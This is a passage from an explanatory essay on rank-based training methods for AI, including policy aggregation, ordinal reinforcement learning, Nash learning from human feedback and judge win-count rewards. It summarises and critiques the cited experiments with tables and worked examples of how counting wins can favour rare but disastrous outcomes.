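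Magnitudes within an objective also help people make trade-offs that a formula can't. Suppose the developer in our example rules out Weak because other policies dominate it, and Eager because its safety is below 8. Someone still has to choose between Cautious and Balanced, and the rankings show only that Cautious is safer and Balanced is more helpful. If they also know that Balanced is 0.1 points less safe and six points more helpful, they can choose it without an exact exchange rate, as long as they are confident that six points of helpfulness matter more than 0.1 points of safety.

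## Which training methods rely on ranks, and how well do they work?

Like strict priority, other methods that rely on ranks use magnitudes somewhere. Some start with complete reward functions and then discard the magnitudes, while others start with plain comparisons and turn them into numbers for training.

### Policy aggregation

Alamdari and colleagues apply voting rules to policies. An agent that may act at random can follow infinitely many policies, so nobody can list a person's full ranking of them. They therefore define a policy's rank for a person as the share of all policies that the person likes less.

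To measure that share, they treat each policy's state-action frequencies as a point in space. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. Because returns are linear in the frequencies, a flat cut through a given policy's point separates the policies the person likes less from those the person likes more. If 80 per cent of the volume lies on the worse side, the policy's rank for that person is 0.8.

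The Borda count then adds up a policy's ranks across people. Approval voting counts how many people have the policy in, say, their top 10 per cent. A third rule, max-quantile, makes the lowest of a policy's ranks as high as possible:

1. Choose a target rank $q$, such as 0.5.
2. For each person, find the return that a share $q$ of all policies fall below.
3. Check whether any single policy gives everybody at least that return.
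4. Raise $q$ if one does, lower it if none does, and repeat until the answer is precise enough.
5. Among the policies that reach the final $q$ for everybody, pick the one with the highest sum of returns.

Some policy has a rank of at least $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, for everybody, however many people there are and whatever they want. The policy at the shape's centre of mass is one example, because Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of mass of such a shape leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side.

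We can see why the guarantee isn't higher with an agent that has three actions and three people who each object to a different one. If the agent takes each action a third of the time, the policies that person 1 likes less are those that take the first action more often. They make up $(2/3)^2$, or 44 per cent, of all policies. No policy does better for everybody, because the agent must take some action at least a third of the time. With more actions and more people of this kind, the figure falls towards 37 per cent. (Alamdari and colleagues' own example has each person favouring one action, but this seems to be the wrong way round, since their figure is then the share of better policies.)

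Like the Borda count, these ranks are sensitive to duplicates. Suppose there are only two actions, A and B, and person 1 wants A while person 2 wants B. Max-quantile takes each action half the time. If we add an exact copy of A, more of the possible policies involve A or its copy, and max-quantile takes one of those two about 71 per cent of the time, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

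Only the rule here is ordinal, because the data are complete reward functions. The last step of max-quantile also adds returns across people, which is the kind of comparison the method was supposed to avoid.

### The warehouse test

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated agent that guards five warehouses and can inspect only one at a time. An uninspected warehouse can go from normal to risky, and then to an incident. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse. The researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, so that one person's factor could be up to twenty times another's.

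They then rescaled everybody's return to run from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best. The Gini index measures inequality in these returns and is 0 when everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, and higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash welfare, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
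| Worst-off person first | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval of top 20 per cent | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval of top 10 per cent | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five people, the difference between max-quantile and the Borda count was not much larger than the standard errors. With ten people, who each cared about a random set of warehouses, max-quantile clearly produced the most equal outcomes, but it had lower Nash welfare than the other rank-based rules.

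The sum's poor result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers added up raw returns but measured equality in rescaled ones. Somebody with a large random factor dominated the sum, which made the outcome look unfair on the Gini index. Favouring that person might be right if the large penalties reflected real stakes, and if they were arbitrary, a developer could rescale the returns before adding them. Alamdari and colleagues tested neither a sum of rescaled returns nor the closest rival to max-quantile, a rule that helps the person with the lowest rescaled return. A rescaled sum might still have produced less equal results, because maximising a sum doesn't directly promote equality.

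The approval rules use the sum to break ties. A lower approval threshold leaves more policies tied, so the sum has more influence. This may be why approving the top 20 per cent produced more inequality than approving the top 10 per cent.

The method is also far from working on language models. The test had only 243 states and six actions, and the researchers estimated the ranks by calculating the returns of 500,000 random policies. They say going beyond thousands of people, states or actions will require better algorithms.

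### Reinforcement learning with ordered rewards

An earlier method discards the magnitudes of the rewards themselves. In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz sort rewards into tiers numbered from worst to best. They argue that a designer can order outcomes more easily than put numbers on them. They also worry that averaging rewards would let a medical system make up for a patient's death by curing several others.

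An ordinary learning agent estimates the total reward it can expect after each action. Theirs estimates how often it will receive each tier. Let $p_o(a)$ be the estimated probability that action $a$ leads to tier $o$. The agent compares two actions by the chance that $a$ gives a better reward than $a'$, and counts a tie as half:

$$P(a\succ a')=\sum_o p_o(a)\Big[\sum_{i<o}p_i(a')+\tfrac12\,p_o(a')\Big].$$

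An action's value is its average chance of winning against the other available actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

Both the rewards and the comparison between them are ordinal, but the agent still needs numbers to account for time, so it discounts the frequency of later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. It then converts these frequencies into probabilities, which loses the total amount of reward. As a result, one good reward followed by the end of the episode looks the same as a long run of equally good rewards.

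Zap and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm. They compared it with ordinary agents that received either the original rewards or rewards changed by subtracting the lowest reward from each and dividing the result by 100.

After 160 episodes of pole balancing with neural networks, the ordinal agent and the ordinary agent with the original rewards both scored close to 150 out of 200. The ordinary agent with changed rewards stayed below 100, but it caught up after 1,000 episodes. On the arm problem, the ordinary agent with the original rewards learned faster. After 1,000 episodes, both it and the ordinal agent succeeded nearly every time, while the agent with changed rewards succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. The ordinal agent needed about twice as much computing time on this problem.

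Shifting and rescaling all the rewards in the same way keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so the changed rewards don't test what happens when a designer gets the magnitudes wrong. The results show that these ordinary agents were sensitive to the unit and the zero point, and a designer could deal with that by rescaling the rewards instead of discarding their magnitudes.

### Nash learning and self-play

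Nash learning from human feedback applies a similar idea to language models, but its comparisons come from people or from a model that predicts people's choices. Halpern and colleagues describe it as optimizing directly against pairwise preferences without first compressing them into a single reward.

We can think of this as a game in which two players each submit a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the winner by choosing the better response. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can improve their chance of winning by switching to another policy. Because the game treats both players alike, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival.

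Because the players have the same options, one policy can learn by playing against itself. In a simple version, each round multiplies the probability of every response $y$ by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

In the majority cycle, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two thirds of the time. Against a policy that gives X 60 per cent of the time and Y and Z 20 per cent each, X wins 50 per cent of the time, Y 43 per cent and Z 57 per cent, so training makes Z more common and Y less common. Once Z is common enough, Y starts winning more often, and later X does. With small steps, the policy keeps circling, but its average over many rounds approaches an equal mixture of the three, which is the maximal lottery. A penalty on drift from the starting model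 makes the policy settle.

A reward model fitted to this cycle would give all three responses the same score. Self-play therefore has no advantage if the policy already mixes them equally, but it can correct an unequal mixture, which the fitted reward can't. Nash learning's distortion guarantee applies to the equilibrium and doesn't cover how close a particular training run will get to it.

The data are ordinal, and the rule doesn't use the size of the gap in any single comparison, but it uses win rates, which are another kind of magnitude. The penalty on drift also requires the developer to decide how large an increase in win rate justifies a given departure from the starting model.

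### Turning a judge's rankings into rewards

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes a judgment about which is better. To use one in training, developers often take the probability it gives to the verdict "A" as response A's reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this works badly. When the model reasons before giving its verdict, the probability tends to move close to 0 or 1. The probability can also reflect the model's confidence rather than how much better the response is.

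Wang and colleagues therefore use only the judge's verdicts. In one version of their method, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the judge compares them with each other, and each response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. This amounts to a form of self-play, since the policy's responses compete with each other.

The second version compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from a reference model. The rewards resemble Borda scores, with the anchors as the other candidates. Because the anchors are fixed, the standard of comparison doesn't change as the policy improves, but the rewards depend on which anchors the developer has.

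The judge can be inconsistent, so the researchers sometimes ask it eight times and take the majority verdict. If the verdicts form a cycle, they look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. For example, if X beats Y by 7 to 1, Y beats Z by 6 to 2 and Z beats X by 5 to 3, the best ranking is X, Y, Z, which contradicts eight votes. (In practice, they use a faster approximation.)

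They trained a judge on about 40,000 human comparisons and used it to train a policy with eight billion parameters. These are the results for the larger of their two judges and a policy that reasons before answering:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | WildBench (chat) | MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Ordinary scalar reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
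| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins against other responses | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Same, with eight votes | 40.0 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Same, with eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Win counts did better than the judge's probability on every benchmark. On the knowledge test, however, this was mostly because the other rewards lowered the model's score, and without the extra votes win counts didn't improve on the starting model.

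The comparison also has an important confound. The probability method compares each response with just one reference, so scoring eight responses takes eight comparisons. Comparing the eight responses with each other takes up to 28, and comparing them with eight anchors takes 64. With eight votes per comparison, that becomes 512. The researchers found that adding votes or anchors usually improved the results, so some of the gain may come from asking the judge more questions. To separate the two effects, they could have averaged the judge's probabilities over the same eight anchors. (They present anchors as a way to save comparisons, but with these numbers the anchors require more.)

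This method discards scores, but Wang and colleagues want the difference between two rewards to be proportional to the true difference in quality. They show that training on such rewards makes the same updates as training on the true qualities, which is an argument for cardinal rewards. They claim that win counts roughly meet this requirement because a much better response beats more competitors.

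That is true only if quality is spread fairly evenly among the responses. When a consistent judge ranks eight responses, their win counts are always 0 through 7. GRPO, the training method, standardizes these counts, so the best response always has an advantage of 1.53, the second-best 1.09 and the worst −1.53. The worst response gets the same advantage whether its flaw is a clumsy sentence or a recommendation to take a lethal dose.

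Magnitudes also matter again when the developer adds another reward. The policy that reasons before answering gets one point for correct formatting and 0.1 points for each win. The best of eight responses beats the other seven, so it earns 0.7 points if its formatting is wrong, less than the one point the worst response earns with correct formatting. The factor of 0.1 would make no difference if wins were the only reward, but here it determines how much a win counts relative to formatting.

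### Ranked lists and survey answers

Annotators can also rank several responses at once. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) train on ranked lists of five responses. Their method makes higher-ranked responses more likely and lower-ranked ones less likely, and gives more weight to pairs further apart in the list. In the ideal result, a response's score depends only on the share of possible responses it beats, much like a policy's rank in policy aggregation.

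One paper compared its method with a version of DPO for ranked lists by measuring how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers from the trained model were preferred 81 per cent of the time with the better variant of the paper's method and 57 per cent with ranked DPO. For a model with eight billion parameters, the figures were 55 and 49 per cent.

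Haldar and colleagues ranked responses using a reward model's scores rather than human judgments. They sorted the responses by score and kept only the lists in which neighbouring scores were far enough apart. So they used magnitudes to choose the data and then trained only on the order, with further weights based on the distance between ranks. They compared ranked lists with pairs but not with the scores themselves, so we can't tell what they lost by discarding the scores.

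Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compare rank-based rewards with rewards that use magnitudes. They trained a small language model to predict how people in different countries would answer survey questions. For each country, a separate model estimated the share of people who would choose each answer, and the reward measured how well the prediction matched these shares. A central server then combined the countries' rewards.

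Some of the rewards compared the predicted shares with the target shares, while others compared only their order. An order-only reward is the same for predictions of 65, 20, 10 and 5 per cent as for 28, 26, 24 and 22 per cent. On a measure of how similar the predicted shares were to the targets, where 1 is a perfect match, models trained on the shares scored about 0.9. Models trained on the order scored about 0.7, which is worse than the 0.82 of a model with no reinforcement learning.

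This isn't surprising for a task that asks for shares. But training on one of the share-based rewards also produced higher scores on what Srewa and colleagues call the Borda reward (about 0.5) than training on the Borda reward itself (about 0.4). This reward gives credit only for answers in exactly the right position, so it provides little guidance when a ranking is nearly right.

The magnitudes in this experiment are numbers of people, not strengths of preference, so the experiment doesn't show what we lose by ignoring how much each person cares. Even the rank-based rewards become numbers, and the server takes their average, maximum or minimum. Averaging them assumes that an improvement of 0.1 matters equally in every country.

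### A 51 per cent chance of a slight improvement

Several of these methods choose the option that wins most often, which can be dangerous. Suppose a medical agent has two treatments. Patients always recover with the standard one. With the new one, 51 per cent recover slightly faster and 49 per cent die. These methods would choose the new treatment because it gives the better result 51 per cent of the time.

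The new treatment has the better outcome 51 per cent of the time, so Zap and colleagues' rule picks it. If we value a slightly faster recovery at 1 and a death at −1,000, relative to the standard treatment, the new one is worth about −489 on average. The rule would make the same choice if death were a million times as bad. Zap and colleagues wanted ordinal rewards partly so that cures couldn't make up for deaths, yet here their rule accepts deaths in exchange for slightly faster recoveries. They suggest that an agent could avoid the lowest tier completely, but that is an additional constraint, and it doesn't help us choose when every treatment carries some risk.

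If we add a third treatment that always kills the patient, the standard treatment beats it every time and the new one beats it 75.5 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The average chance of winning is then 74.5 per cent for the standard treatment and 63.3 per cent for the new one, so the agent chooses the standard treatment. It makes this safe choice only because a treatment that nobody would use is available.

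If a judge compared one patient's outcome under each treatment, Nash learning would pick the new treatment whether or not the lethal one was an option, because the new treatment beats each alternative more than half the time.

A language model that can choose freely would avoid the bad outcome by always giving the slightly better response. The problem arises when the policy can't give the better responses without the bad outcome. For example, a change in training might make a model slightly better on 51 per cent of prompts and disastrously worse on the rest. A method that counts wins would favour the change, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example with three prompts. Wang and colleagues' rewards can do the same, because they give narrow and overwhelming wins the same weight.

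The mistake comes from comparing outcomes one at a time. Almost any judge who compared the two treatments as a whole, knowing the risks, would choose the standard one, and that choice is also an ordinal comparison. Policy aggregation avoids the mistake for each person because it ranks whole policies by their expected returns. When different people's rankings are combined, approval voting could still pick a policy that slightly benefits 51 people and ruins 49. Max-quantile would look for a policy that all 100 people rank reasonably high.

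### Arbitrary and inflated scores

Because these methods ignore the size of rewards, they are also protected from badly scaled numbers. If a designer accidentally writes −1,000,000 instead of −1,000 for a death, Zap and colleagues' agent behaves exactly as before. If a judge scores everything between 0.50 and 0.51, its rankings still give Wang and colleagues' policy a clear signal. Someone who multiplies all their rewards by ten gains no influence over max-quantile, except in its final tie-break if that uses raw returns.

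Normalization would also correct the multiplication by ten, but not the misprinted penalty. Policy aggregation protects less against a single wrong value than its use of ranks suggests. If someone exaggerates the penalty for an incident in one warehouse, but not in the others they care about, their expected returns change, and so does their ranking of policies.

People can also misreport the order itself. Alamdari and colleagues point out that no reasonable voting rule prevents people from gaining by lying about their rankings, and they conjecture that the same is true of rules for choosing policies. They think such manipulation would be difficult if the developer infers rewards from behaviour, because people would have to act against their own preferences in just the right way to shift the final policy in their favour. Lying is much easier for an annotator who only has to click on the worse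 response.
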